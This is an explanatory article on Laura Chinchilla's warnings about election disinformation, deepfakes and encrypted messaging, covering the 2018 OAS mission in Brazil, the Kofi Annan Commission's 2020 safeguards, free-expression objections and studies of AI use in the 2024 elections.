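# Laura Chinchilla on AI-generated disinformation, deepfakes and election integrity

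## Brazil's 2018 election and the first warning about deepfakes

Laura Chinchilla is a political scientist who was president of Costa Rica from 2010 to 2014. She has since led election observation missions for the Organization of American States (OAS), including those to the United States in 2016 and Brazil in 2018. During the Brazilian campaign, she warned that false content was spreading in ways that neither the authorities nor her observers had prepared for. In January 2019, she also warned about deepfakes.

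Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive, while misinformation is false content spread without that intention. *Disinformation in Democracies* (Braga, Bandeira and colleagues, 2019), a study of Latin America's 2018 elections for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also draws this distinction. A story that a campaign worker invents and spreads as disinformation becomes misinformation when someone who believes it forwards it. A deepfake is video, image or audio made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not.

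Micro-targeting means sending different political messages to small groups of voters, chosen using their personal data. One group might get messages about taxes and another about crime, and neither sees the other's messages. Algorithmic manipulation means exploiting the systems that choose what users see online. If a platform favours posts that get many reactions, a campaign can fake reactions, for example with automated accounts, so that the platform shows the post to more real people.

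### The OAS mission in Brazil

Jair Bolsonaro, a far-right congressman, won the first round of Brazil's presidential election on 7 October 2018 and faced Fernando Haddad of the left-wing Workers' Party in a runoff on 28 October. MercoPress' *OAS Observation Mission Visits Brazil ahead of October elections* (2018) reports that the OAS was observing a Brazilian election for the first time. Chinchilla's team for the runoff had 30 specialists and observers in the country and six more watching Brazilians vote abroad, a small number for an electorate of 147 million.

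Much of the false content that worried the team travelled through WhatsApp, a messaging service owned by Facebook and used by about 120 million Brazilians. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender and recipients can read them, not the company, the police or an election court. Outsiders can't see a false post in a private group, count its shares, look for the account that first posted it or reply to it, as they could on an open platform.

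Marco Konopacki of ITS Rio, a Brazilian technology institute, added a further difficulty at a conference that Brazil's election authority held in May 2019, which appears in Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Seminário Internacional Fake News e Eleições* (2019). A video arrives on WhatsApp with almost no context, such as who has seen it, answered it or passed it on. Konopacki put the number of people a message could reach after a few taps at up to 65,000. (A group could hold 256 members, and 256 full groups come to 65,536 people.)

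On 25 October, three days before the runoff, Chinchilla met Haddad and his running mate in São Paulo at their coalition's request, and then spoke to reporters. She said that what she saw in Brazil "may be the first of its kind", Mello (2018) reported in *Spread of fake news in Brazil unprecedented, says OAS*. She said WhatsApp mattered because authorities find a private network hard to scrutinise, and because people believe what they read there when it comes from those closest to them. The second reason would apply to any service that families use to talk to each other, encrypted or not.

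Chinchilla also told the news agency AFP that observers had been looking out for false news since the 2016 US election but "weren't prepared for" its move from public networks into private ones, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Fake news a 'constant worry' in Brazil vote, say OAS observers* (2018). Haddad's side had given her written allegations that business executives were paying to spread messages against the Workers' Party on WhatsApp, and she passed these to the electoral authorities and the police. The newspaper Folha de S.Paulo had published a similar allegation in mid-October, which Bolsonaro denied. When Chinchilla discussed remedies that day, she spoke mainly about voters' need to learn to tell what was true from what was not.

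The mission set out its collective view after the vote, in the OAS's *A Missão da OEA parabeniza o povo brasileiro que votou em paz* (2018). Its tone is more balanced than that of the press coverage on 25 October. The observers attributed the false news to followers of different political camps and regretted that several of them had made "irresponsible use" of digital tools. They found that false information had increased between the two rounds and had spread to WhatsApp. They saw the mass spread of disinformation through encrypted systems as new compared with other countries. Some of the disinformation attacked the electoral system, which the mission praised for its fast and secure results.

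The mission also described a fairly busy response. The election authority had opened a website to rebut false claims. WhatsApp told the mission, in a phone call a few days before the runoff, that it had deleted hundreds of thousands of spam accounts, begun legal action against companies that sent bulk messages, and started to label forwarded messages so that readers would know the sender had not written them. (The mission relayed these figures as the company's own account.) For the future the observers recommended:

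- teaching digital and media literacy, through public campaigns and in education;
- holding parties, activists and sympathisers to an ethical duty to stop false news;
- turning the election authority's advisory council on the internet into a permanent forum for studying the problem.

None of this would have let anyone see what people posted in a WhatsApp group, and the mission did not propose weakening encryption. Luís Roberto Barroso, who later presided over the election authority, said that many of the mission's suggestions "are being implemented or are being considered", according to Caribbean News Global's *OAS to observe municipal elections in Brazil*. He was referring to all of the mission's advice, which ranged from voting machines to candidate registration, so his remark is weak evidence about the advice on disinformation in particular.

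### What researchers could and could not measure

Researchers could see some of the content because many WhatsApp groups were open to anyone with an invitation link. A team at the Federal University of Minas Gerais monitored 347 of these groups. Cristina Tardáguila, who ran the fact-checking agency Lupa, said in Inter-American Dialogue's *How Much Is Fake News Influencing Latin Elections?* that only four of the 50 most shared images in them were completely true. Konopacki's team joined 110 groups for a week in October, analysed almost 27,000 messages, and found accounts that were probably at least partly automated.

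These striking numbers come from an unusual sample. Groups that advertise their invitation links are likely to be made up of political enthusiasts, and nobody observed the family chats that Chinchilla said people trusted. Most of the 347 groups supported Bolsonaro because there were more such groups to find, so the sample can't be used to compare the two camps. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), the Atlantic Council's team for tracing disinformation, acknowledged in *#ElectionWatch* that encryption made it almost impossible to verify WhatsApp's reputation as a main channel.

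DFRLab found that the false stories on WhatsApp, about voting fraud, sexual morality and corruption in the Workers' Party, were the same ones that circulated on Facebook and Twitter. This complicates the focus on encryption, because people were apparently not using WhatsApp's privacy to send things they would not post openly. The researchers concluded that WhatsApp's intimate, private and encrypted setting seemed to matter more than the kinds of story people told there, because users tended to trust what family and friends sent them. That fits the second of Chinchilla's two reasons.

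In the Inter-American Dialogue's exchange after the election, Chinchilla described a "misinformation tsunami" but did not claim that it had decided the result. She also credited digital tools with letting a candidate who had seven seconds of television advertising reach the public, and with helping citizens inspect campaign money. Tardáguila thought it was too early to measure how the misinformation affected votes, and Silvio Waisbord, a media scholar at George Washington University, thought we might never know.

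### The objection from Bolsonaro's supporters

Bolsonaro's supporters took the remarks of 25 October as an intervention on Haddad's behalf. According to Q Costa Rica's *Costa Rica’s Laura Chinchilla Criticized In Brazil Prior to Historic Election*, they posted photographs of Chinchilla as president beside Raúl Castro and Hugo Chávez, and of her meetings with the Workers' Party leader Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. They also brought up an old Costa Rican controversy about a private plane and her supposed link to a failed road concession for OAS, a construction company that has the same initials as the Organization of American States but is unrelated to it.

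Most of this is guilt by association, but it contains a fair point. An observer has to look impartial as well as be impartial. Chinchilla spoke three days before the vote, right after meeting one candidate, about a problem that candidate was complaining about the loudest. She had not yet met Bolsonaro's team.

Q Costa Rica reports no answer from Chinchilla to the attacks. But she had told reporters the same day that she had also received and forwarded complaints of false news from Bolsonaro's team. In its later statement, the mission said it had tried to meet as many of the people involved as possible. It also condemned the violent attack on Bolsonaro during the campaign. On 27 October, Brazilian fact-checkers examined a cruder version of the charge, which claimed that the OAS delegation was auditing the election and meeting only with the Workers' Party. CIMPLE Explorer (2018), a database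 of such checks, lists that claim as not credible. The mission therefore did not exclude one side, though the timing of the press remarks left it open to criticism.

### Four threats in "Digital Dangers to Democracy"

Three months later, Chinchilla discussed the Brazilian experience in a wider context in *Digital Dangers to Democracy*, an article for the opinion service Project Syndicate. She wrote it as the new chair of the Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age, which had launched that month and was about to start work. The Taipei Times reprinted the article on 31 January 2019. This short advocacy piece names four threats but offers no detailed remedies, and the evidence for the four is very uneven.

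Chinchilla begins with a commercial industry for interfering in elections. Some people study the 2016 US campaign to prevent a repeat, while others study it to learn how to interfere. Consultants already pitch social media, false news and micro-targeting to clients as ways to swing a vote, so any side can buy these methods. For evidence she points to these sales pitches, without naming a firm, and to allegations about a US Senate race in Alabama (which she dates to 2018, though the vote took place in December 2017). Neither shows that the methods work, and she speaks conditionally, asking how other countries will fare if outsiders can influence one as powerful as the United States.

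Better evidence that such an industry existed comes from other sources. Gerardo de Icaza, who directed the OAS's department for election observation, told the 2019 conference about an expensive Miami consultant who specialised in inventing rumours. In El Salvador in 2014, this consultant tried to hurt the left's candidate by spreading a story that a crashed Ferrari belonged to a former left-wing president. Braga and colleagues found a market in Mexico for automated accounts and for likes and shares. In Brazil, however, they judged the disinformation to be mostly organic, spread by ordinary people in a polarised country who passed on what they wanted to believe. An interference industry therefore explains less of the disinformation in Brazil than Chinchilla's article might suggest.

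Chinchilla next discusses home assistants such as Alexa, Siri and Google Home. They return one answer, whereas a search engine returns a list of results that the user can compare. She expects people to search and question less as a result, and the few companies that choose the answer to gain more power over what the public believes. Unlike algorithmic manipulation, this harm does not require anyone to game the system from outside. Her claim is a forecast, and she cites no study of how people use such devices and no election in which one played a part.

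Deepfakes are the third threat, and the argument again rests on an event that had not happened. Chinchilla describes AI-made video as "indistinguishable from authentic footage" and asks the reader to imagine a fabricated clip of Iran's president telling military chiefs to prepare an invasion of Israel. Her example ends with the clip spreading rapidly online.

If no viewer can tell by eye that the clip is fake, Iran's denial won't show whether it is real, because Iran would also deny a real one. Specialists need time to examine the file, and in the meantime governments, investors and frightened people have to decide what to do. Some of them may act on an order that nobody gave. This first harm is false belief. It depends on a particular video convincing a particular audience, and it can do damage even if the correction arrives the next morning.

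The second harm is the loss of trust in true recordings. Chinchilla writes that overall trust in video will fall as deepfakes spread, and that we may lose confidence in our ability to tell what is real in democratic politics. This can happen even if no fake fools anyone, because people only need to know that convincing fakes exist. If a real recording showed a president giving a criminal order, the president could call it a deepfake, and a public that has learned to doubt video may disregard it. Chinchilla does not state that last step, but it follows from what she says.

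Telling voters that any video might be fake should protect them somewhat against the first harm, but it could easily make the second worse.

The disinformation DFRLab documented in Brazil was much cruder than deepfakes. In one video, a voter pressed "1" on a voting machine, apparently to enter Bolsonaro's number, 17, and the machine seemed to complete a vote for Haddad, number 13, by itself. The election court showed that a second person, off camera, had pressed the "3". A newly elected deputy from Bolsonaro's party shared the video on Facebook, where it drew 3.97 million views. Another popular image presented a starving man as a Venezuelan and a warning to Brazil, but the photograph came from Syria. Neither trick needs AI, so Chinchilla's warning about deepfakes was a prediction that a new technique would add to an already large problem.

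Encrypted messaging is the last of the four threats listed and the only one Chinchilla had seen up close. WhatsApp then had more than 1.5 billion monthly users in 180 countries. She writes that people had used it to spread rumours and stoke violence in Brazil, Mexico and India, much as others had used Facebook in Sri Lanka, Myanmar and Bangladesh. Encryption and anonymity make it hard to find the source of a rumour or judge how far anyone is using the service to manipulate an election. This also weakens her case, because outsiders who can't gauge the scale of the manipulation can't show that it was decisive.

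Chinchilla acknowledges that the same features are "potent protections" for citizens who fight for democratic rights under murderous authoritarian regimes. Nobody outside the group can read their messages or find out who wrote them, which protects these citizens but frustrates election observers. A service can't offer this secrecy to dissidents and withhold it from people spreading rumours, since it has no way to tell them apart. Chinchilla does not resolve this conflict. Konopacki, speaking a few months later, opposed breaking encryption, which he considered a step backwards for rights. He wanted investigators to get better at identifying organised groups from their patterns of activity, which they can study without reading everybody's messages.

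### The foreword of March 2019

Chinchilla returned to the subject in her foreword to *Disinformation in Democracies*, which the Atlantic Council published on 28 March 2019. Braga and colleagues take sole responsibility for the findings.

The foreword repeats the January article's broad concern and adds an account of why the response was slow. She writes that governments, technology companies, civil society and the media did not yet fully understand the problem, and that they disagreed on what to do because their motives differed. Laws were out of date, and technology was moving faster than legislators. She also asks how a society can protect free expression while it fights disinformation, which the January article touches on only when discussing encryption. She warns that failure to understand the problem and coordinate a response could undermine public trust in democracy "for decades".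 She gives no evidence for that time span, so it reads as a judgement rather than an estimate. The foreword does not mention deepfakes, which she had named two months earlier.

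## The safeguards proposed by the Kofi Annan Commission in 2020

Kofi Annan, secretary-general of the United Nations from 1997 to 2007, announced a new commission on elections and social media in February 2018. In *Digital Threats to Democracy*, Annan (2018) doubted that national laws could control online politics, partly because companies store so much of their data abroad. He also warned open societies not to damage free expression by overreacting. Annan died before the work began, and Laura Chinchilla chaired the commission.

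Its members included Yves Leterme, a former Belgian prime minister who had led International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports elections, and former presidents Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico and Toomas Hendrik Ilves of Estonia. Ory Okolloh, a Kenyan lawyer and activist, and Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, were also members. Facebook, Twitter, the Austrian government and several foundations helped fund the work. The members say in *Protecting Electoral Integrity in the Digital Age* (2020) that this mix of funders did not compromise their independence. They do criticize the platforms harshly, accusing them of denying evidence of harm and running smear campaigns against critics.

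The commissioners spent a year consulting experts and officials in Brazil, Mexico, Kenya, Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and India, and commissioned research on Latin America, Africa and Asia. Stephen Stedman, a Stanford political scientist, supervised the research and helped draft the text. Chinchilla wrote the foreword. According to Marcucci's *How to Strengthen Democracy in the Digital Age*, she presented the work in Geneva on 24 January 2020, a day after its release in Davos. The findings and 13 recommendations are the commissioners' collective view.

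In the Kofi Annan Foundation's launch statement, Chinchilla said that much of the world's attention had gone to "digital threats and foreign manipulation of elections afflicting Western countries". The Commission was looking instead at the Global South (roughly Africa, Latin America and much of Asia), where she saw both vulnerable new democracies and "promising democratic developments". Her foreword is more cautious than her January 2019 article. She attributes the claims about echo chambers and micro-targeting to "some" and "others", and calls for a look at the "factual role" technology plays.

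### Why some democracies are more exposed

The commissioners argue that social media intensifies existing political divisions, especially affective polarization, in which people dislike and distrust the other party's supporters as well as disagreeing with them. They do not think social media caused large-scale polarization, which has been growing in the United States since the 1970s, long before smartphones.

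An election stays peaceful when the losers expect to be able to compete again, which the commissioners call mutual security. In a country with a lot of trust, most people will dismiss a false story that the other side plans to rig the count and then ban its opponents. But where the parties already fear each other, supporters may conclude that losing once means losing forever, and begin to see cheating or violence as self-defence. Past election violence makes that fear more believable. Partisan newspapers and broadcasters repeat the rumour as news, and people who distrust the media ignore the correction.

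Many new democracies in the Global South have several of these conditions at once. The commissioners add that platforms rushed into Myanmar, Sri Lanka and Kenya without considering how people in divided societies would use their products. But geography is only a rough guide to the risk. One polarization ranking they cite puts the United States 98th out of 178 countries, far closer to India (102nd) and Brazil (117th) than to Norway (1st).

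The mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it where it matters most. The commissioners admit that most research covers the United States and Europe, and that platforms have released little data on Africa, Asia and Latin America. They also reject the idea that democracies are overwhelmed by disinformation. In Sweden, a third of the links shared on Twitter led to "junk news", while in Brazil junk news made up 1.2 percent of Twitter content about the 2018 election. These figures measure slightly different things, and the Brazilian one leaves out WhatsApp. Still, Brazil was the more fragile democracy, so the amount of false content on a platform is a poor measure of the danger.

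Some press summaries were much more dramatic than the Commission's report. CDDRL's *Elections Globally Are Under Threat. Here's How to Protect Them*, a page from a Stanford research centre, quotes Wired as reporting that the Commission found "irrevocable harm to global electoral integrity" from social media. The phrase "irrevocable harm" does not appear in the Commission's text. The commissioners call the effects of digital technologies "neither uniform nor uniformly negative", and mention modest gains in voting and political engagement in Africa and Latin America. Modern Diplomacy's *Digital technologies* and the Kofi Annan Foundation's own project page both list as a finding that democracies in the Global South are "the most vulnerable". The full text uses the weaker phrase "particularly vulnerable".

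### What voters, election authorities, candidates and platforms would do

The Commission had no power to impose anything. Some of its recommendations need legislation, while others are appeals to people's better nature.

The commission proposed digital and media literacy programmes for voters, which public authorities would run in schools and through public interest broadcasting. People would learn to ask who is behind a message, whose interest it serves, and why they are inclined to believe it. This defence applies to disinformation of every kind, but nobody can enforce it. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Stanford Experts Publish Recommendations to Safeguard Democratic Elections Around the World*, Stedman warned that bad teaching could make citizens distrust all media, good and bad.

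The commissioners want election authorities to train staff in cybersecurity and to be able to call in standing international teams if they face hacking, foreign interference or hate speech that threatens to turn violent. The teams would come only on request, so an authority controlled by the ruling party could choose not to invite them. The commissioners also want national partnerships against disinformation, and cite Mexico's 2018 election as a model. Mexico's election authority signed agreements with Facebook, Twitter and Google, and supported Verificado, a fact-checking project of more than 60 organisations. A separate monitoring system, Certeza, identified 217 cases of political disinformation on election day. The commissioners call this approach effective, but the figures measure how much work people did, not whether voters believed the corrections.

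The Kofi Annan Commission endorsed a call from the Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity for candidates and parties to sign a pledge to reject deceptive digital practices. The pledge would rule out stolen data, fabricated material, collusion with foreign governments and "manipulated imagery such as shallow fakes, deep fakes, and deep nudes". A shallow fake is a crude edit that needs no AI, such as the video that made the American politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk. A deep nude is a fake nude image made with AI.

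*The Pledge for Election Integrity*, from the Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity, calls on parties and candidates to commit themselves voluntarily and creates no legal duty. The commissioners cite Nigeria's 2015 Abuja Accord as a precedent. Presidential candidates promised, with Annan as witness, not to incite violence, after more than 800 people had died around the previous election. The commissioners call the accord a clear success, though one calmer election can't show that the promise was the cause. The accord also covered only a few famous people whom a committee could watch, whereas almost anyone can make a deepfake.

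Platforms would help enforce the pledge by selling political advertising only to candidates and groups that had signed it, and by judging each advertisement against it. Stedman explained that Facebook would reject an advertisement that used a deepfake. A candidate who broke the pledge would therefore lose paid reach.

The Commission also asks platforms to let users choose whether they see political advertising, and to name the actual people who pay for it. To catch disinformation, threats and voter suppression early, platforms would hire experts who know the local language and culture, and have people review posts that spread beyond a certain point. They would also form a coalition to track campaigns that move from one service to another, as they already do for terrorism and child exploitation. Among these measures, the commissioners name an outside enforcer only for the labelling of automated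 accounts, where governments would impose fines.

### Advertising law, research data and foreign interference

The recommendations on political advertising are the most specific of the 13. Public authorities would:

- define a political advertisement in law;
- make platforms publish who bought each one, for how much, whom it targeted and what it showed;
- set a minimum size for the audience;
- ban digital political advertising for at least 48 hours before an election.

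The first three safeguards mainly address micro-targeting. A public archive would let journalists and rivals compare what a campaign had promised different groups, and a minimum audience size would stop campaigns from targeting very small groups of voters.

Political advertising is hard to define. The commissioners mention a razor advertisement that campaigned against sexual harassment, and news organisations that pay to promote their political reporting. By 2020 the companies had each set different rules. Twitter had decided to refuse advertisements that mentioned candidates, while Facebook exempted politicians from fact-checking. The commissioners thought that profit-seeking companies should not settle such questions.

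Even a good advertising law would miss a lot of disinformation. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake accounts during the 2016 US campaign, bought just over $100,000 of Facebook advertising. But its unpaid posts, pages and groups reached more than 126 million Americans.

Governments would also compel platforms to share privacy-protected data with certified academic institutions. Researchers could then test, for example, whether YouTube's recommendations push viewers towards extremism, on which existing studies disagree. Nate Persily, one of the commissioners, had worked with Facebook on a voluntary scheme to give researchers data, but Stedman said progress was so slow that they had lost patience. Data sharing would not give researchers access to the encrypted chats that worried Chinchilla in Brazil, and none of the 13 recommendations deals with encryption.

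The commissioners propose that democratic governments agree a convention separating legitimate help with another country's elections from unlawful meddling. Defenders of Russian interference often compare it with Western support for parties and civil society abroad, and the commissioners think the best reply is to put the difference in writing. They do not specify a court or penalty. They also want governments to certify political consultants who work across borders and to bar firms that break the rules. Chinchilla had discussed this interference industry in her 2019 article. The commissioners add that people had largely overstated the effectiveness of its best-known firm, Cambridge Analytica.

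### A fake video two days before the vote

On the Friday morning before a Sunday election, a country that has adopted all of these safeguards might face an AI-generated video in which a candidate seems to admit taking a bribe.

If a rival campaign tries to run the video as an advertisement, the 48-hour ban stops it without anyone having to decide whether the video is real. Unfortunately, the ban also stops the victim from buying advertisements to deny it. If the rival had tried on Wednesday, the platform would have had to spot the fake itself and refuse it under the pledge.

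More likely, someone posts the video for free from an anonymous account. That person has signed nothing, and the advertising rules don't apply to the post. The early warning system should send the post to a human reviewer before it goes viral, but if it flags posts by how fast they spread, some people will already have seen the video. A reviewer who knows the country may suspect a fake within minutes but need hours to be sure. The commissioners do not say whether a doubtful video should stay up in the meantime. If the reviewer acts, the coalition can alert other platforms, and labels on automated accounts will show viewers that some of the video's popularity is artificial.

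By Friday evening the candidate has denied everything. Mexico's experience suggests that fact-checkers can handle cases within a day, but their correction then has to reach the people who saw the video and convince them. No reviewer can see the copies on WhatsApp, so the country depends on voters there to think before forwarding the video or to send it to fact-checkers, as Mexicans could through Verificado's WhatsApp channel.

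The Commission's other safeguards come too late to protect the vote. Researchers may trace the video's spread months afterwards, a party that broke its pledge may be publicly shamed, and a foreign government may face a complaint under the convention. The Commission proposes no rule for postponing or rerunning a vote.

### The free-expression objection

Rules against false content can also be used against critics and journalists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, warned of this danger in *Disinformation in electoral contexts* (2019), a submission to an OAS consultation. The submission came a year before the Commission's report, so it can be used to test the Commission's ideas but is not a reply to them.

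EFF argues that falsity is too vague a standard for restricting speech, because somebody has to decide what is false, and opinion and satire can't be proved true or false. It cites Freedom House, an American group that monitors liberties, which counted 13 countries that had prosecuted citizens for spreading "fake news". A Rwandan blogger received ten years in prison for incitement and spreading rumours after questioning the official account of the 1994 genocide. Brazilian legislators had introduced more than 15 bills on false news. One proposed up to eight years in prison, and another would have fined companies 50 million reais (about $12.8 million) if they did not delete false posts within 24 hours, which would lead them to delete anything doubtful.

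EFF proposes a much narrower alternative. Independent courts could hold authors civilly liable after publication if they harmed someone's rights and either knew a claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Platforms would tell users why they had removed a post and let them appeal.

The commissioners agree with much of this. They criticise Germany's 2017 law, which threatened platforms with fines for leaving clearly unlawful posts up for more than 24 hours, because it encouraged platforms to remove too much, and they note that Russia and Venezuela had copied it. They condemn internet shutdowns, warn against making companies the "arbiters of truth", and do not propose a crime of spreading false news. Most of their safeguards deal with money, automation and concealment. Spending records and bot labels work the same way whether a message is true or false, so it is harder for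 officials to use them against true statements they dislike.

That answer does not cover the advertising pledge. Stedman wanted Facebook to refuse an advertisement that "grotesquely distorts the facts", which requires the kind of judgement EFF does not trust companies to make. The recommendations include no right of appeal. The certification of consultants could also be abused, since a government could refuse to certify the firm its opponents use. The commissioners call anonymity essential to democracy, but they want platforms to name everyone who funds a political advertisement, which could expose a dissident in a repressive state. These risks are greatest where regulators lack independence, including in many of the countries the Commission most wanted to protect.

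### Which proposals others have taken up

The clearest follow-up came from the Kofi Annan Foundation itself, which helped Kenya's Centre for Multiparty Democracy write a local version of the pledge, according to the foundation's *Digital Pledge for Kenya*. The version for the 2022 election had six commitments, including one to avoid gender-based violence, according to its *Elections & Democracy in the Digital Age*. The foundation's *Kenya Post Election Review Roundtable* (2022) stressed the pledge's usefulness, but the foundation was assessing a project it had sponsored.

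The Foundation also built the election vulnerability index that the Commission had recommended for deciding which elections need close attention. *Introducing a new tool to Predict Election-Related Violence* presented the tool in March 2023. It now has two indexes, one for the overall risk of violence and one for the part that social media and digital tools may play. The 2026–2027 edition ranks Tajikistan, Burundi and Equatorial Guinea highest on the digital index. All three are authoritarian states, where outsiders have little room to help, rather than the struggling new democracies Chinchilla spoke of at the launch.

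On 16 February 2024, according to the think tank Bruegel, 20 technology firms signed an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-made audio, video and images that fake what candidates or election officials say or do. This is close to the coalition of platforms that the Commission wanted, though the resemblance does not show that the Commission inspired it. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* called the accord "largely symbolic".

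European political parties signed a voluntary code before the 2024 European Parliament election, the news agency dpa reported. They promised to use campaign technology, including AI, ethically and transparently, and not to manipulate voters with fake accounts or bots. The code allows AI-generated content if the party labels it clearly, whereas the pledge the Kofi Annan Commission endorsed four years earlier asked candidates not to use deepfakes at all.

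## Chinchilla's warnings in the years of generative AI, and what elections showed

Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a couple of years, almost anyone could try to make the kind of fake that Chinchilla had asked readers to imagine in 2019. Few of her published statements since then mention AI, and those few call for rules on it but don't mention deepfakes. She has talked more about disinformation in general, the power of technology companies, and citizens' loss of faith in democratic government.

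### From the infodemic to the technology companies

In *Democracia y pandemia*, a lecture printed by Mexico's election authority, Chinchilla (2023) described an "infodemic", a crisis of disinformation that had come with the rapid growth of social networks. Covid-19 had given governments an excuse to concentrate power and weaken electoral guarantees, and she thought the infodemic deepened the damage. She blamed digital technology for polarizing debate and creating bubbles in which people rarely hear a balanced argument, but she also called it a great opportunity for democracy. Her latest figures are from 2021, with projections for 2022, so she probably gave the lecture before ChatGPT existed.

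Most of the decline she described had other causes. Support for democracy in Latin America had fallen from 60 percent in 2000 to 48 percent in 2018, according to the survey she used, and 73 percent of people thought that governments served powerful groups. Disinformation can exploit this discontent, but it didn't create all of it. A country could therefore remove disinformation from its social networks and still have many voters who would accept an undemocratic government.

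She made a similar diagnosis in April 2025, when the Inter American Press Association (IAPA) invited her to talk with Silvio Waisbord, the media scholar who had discussed Brazil's 2018 election with her. In IAPA's account of the conversation, *Laura Chinchilla* (2025), she attributed the crisis to governments that can't meet people's needs. She proposed reforming the state and giving citizens more ways to take part in decisions and hold institutions to account. The account doesn't mention AI or disinformation, even though her audience were news publishers.

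Chinchilla's fullest recent statement on technology is *World Turned Upside Down*, an essay written shortly before the November 2025 summit between the European Union and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC). The essay lists four factors that undermine democracy: strained social contracts, authoritarian leaders, insecurity and, last, disinformation. She connects disinformation with the "undue power of technology companies" and accuses major firms, which she doesn't name, of ignoring or even pressuring authorities in Europe and Latin America who tried to enforce the law.

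As a safeguard, Chinchilla proposes that governments agree on international frameworks for regulating technology companies. Governments would listen to the companies' views, but only democratically elected bodies would set the limits. She wants Latin America to learn from Europe's digital rules, and both regions to promote wider frameworks for AI, similar to the Global Digital Compact that United Nations members adopted in 2024. She concedes that technology is hard to regulate and that too many rules can hold back innovation.

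In *Democracia*, a newspaper column published on 7 November, Türk and Chinchilla (2025) put forward the same four factors and also asked for joint rules on AI. Danilo Türk, a former president of Slovenia, then led Club de Madrid, a forum of former democratic presidents and prime ministers. He and Chinchilla wrote that the unregulated power of technology companies makes disinformation worse, but they left out the accusation that firms had pressured authorities, which Chinchilla made alone.

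In Brazil in 2018, Chinchilla spoke mainly about voters' need to recognise false content. By 2025 she placed much more of the responsibility on companies and the governments that regulate them, but she still didn't say what a rule on AI should require. A law could make campaigns label synthetic video, make platforms remove certain fakes within hours, or make AI companies ensure their systems' output is traceable, and each would fail in different ways. The Kofi Annan Commission's advertising rules of 2020 were far more specific.

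Chinchilla's evidence for the danger mostly shows that people are worried about it. She cites a survey in which 38 percent of EU citizens called false and misleading information the greatest threat to democracy. She also says that disinformation and misinformation rank as the most severe global risk in both the short and the long term, but the World Economic Forum, which produced the ranking, put them first only over the next two years. Over ten years, its experts ranked extreme weather higher. Neither survey measures how many voters a false story has persuaded.

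The essay also leaves a conflict unresolved. Chinchilla warns about popular elected leaders who use legal tricks to weaken the courts and other checks, but she gives elected bodies the sole authority to set limits on technology companies. Such a leader could use that authority to make platforms delete criticism, which is close to what the Electronic Frontier Foundation had warned about in 2019. Independent courts might prevent this, but they are among the first institutions such a leader attacks.

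### Statements as president of Club de Madrid

Chinchilla succeeded Türk as president of Club de Madrid on 1 January 2026. A press breakfast two weeks later covered disinformation and technology's effect on democratic processes, according to Europa Press' *Laura Chinchilla se reúne con la prensa en Madrid* (2026). Club de Madrid's *Laura Chinchilla meets with the press in Madrid* lists the same subjects but does not quote her on them. She talked about "holding the line against disinformation" in an undated podcast from IE, a Spanish university, according to the summary in IE Insights' *Laura Chinchilla on Leading with Passion, Empathy, and Integrity*.

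In *Laura Chinchilla Miranda, Former President of Costa Rica*, an interview of 23 June, Lilienström (2026) asked Chinchilla about the Economist Intelligence Unit's index of democracy, which had stopped falling after eight years. She thought this might be a pause rather than a recovery, because the causes of the decline "remain firmly in place". She named disinformation as one of those causes, along with polarization, distrust, inequality and the rise of populist and authoritarian movements. She also listed disinformation among the pressures on American democracy.

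In the same interview she called digital governance a global public good, like health or a stable climate, that countries need new ways to protect and finance. This suggests a role for international cooperation, since a small country can't do much on its own about a platform based abroad. She didn't apply the idea to elections, and Lilienström didn't ask her about AI in elections.

Club de Madrid did take up AI that month. It partnered with RegulatingAI, an organisation led by Sanjay Puri, on a discussion whose conclusions were to go to the United Nations, according to EIN Presswire's *RegualtingAI's Sanjay Puri and Club de Madrid Lead Global Call* (2026). Tarja Halonen, a former president of Finland, stressed AI literacy. Obiageli Ezekwesili, a former Nigerian education minister, proposed a minimum set of global principles that each country could adapt. Chinchilla was not on the panel. The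 reported discussion was mostly about economic growth, unequal access to AI and who is responsible when an automated decision causes harm.

In November 2026 Chinchilla went to Miami for a meeting of Grupo IDEA, which La Prensa's *Expresidentes iberoamericanos premiarán a María Corina Machado en un foro en Miami* (2026) describes as a group of right-wing and centre-right former presidents. The theme was how to protect well-being without sacrificing freedom in the age of AI. Pimentel's interview *Laura Chinchilla*, published a few days earlier, led with her concern that people's acceptance of "mano dura" (iron-fist) governments puts democracies in question. The headline expresses that concern and is not a warning about AI.

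Colon (2026), in *Nine Former Ibero-American Leaders Convene in Miami to Discuss Ending Dictatorships*, lists Chinchilla on the panel about freedom and the rule of law, with former leaders of Ecuador, Bolivia and the Dominican Republic. Four other former presidents were on the panel about control of the digital space, which covered social media, the algorithms that shape public opinion, and the risk that technology regulation becomes a tool of censorship. The risk of censorship bears directly on the conflict in Chinchilla's 2025 essay. Colon reports her general warning about security concerns overriding institutions and fundamental rights, but quotes nothing from her panel.

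### AI in the elections of 2024

Many countries voted in 2024, the first full year in which campaigns everywhere could easily get hold of generative AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined what people had done with it in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). The 78 items are individual uses of AI, which the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world. (Some later accounts wrongly turn them into 78 elections.)

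Kapoor and Narayanan found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI-generated presenters so that the government could not punish the person reading the news. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, and concluded that an image editor, a video editor or an actor could have made it fairly cheaply. They thought the bigger problem was demand, because people accept false content that fits what they already believe.

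This agrees with what researchers saw in Brazil in 2018, and it counts against the idea that convincing deepfakes are uniquely powerful. But the study is a limited test of Chinchilla's 2019 warning. WIRED could only collect cases that somebody had noticed, so it would have missed fakes that stayed in private chats or were good enough to escape detection. And we can't use the low price of copying one video by hand to estimate the price of making thousands of versions for different groups of voters.

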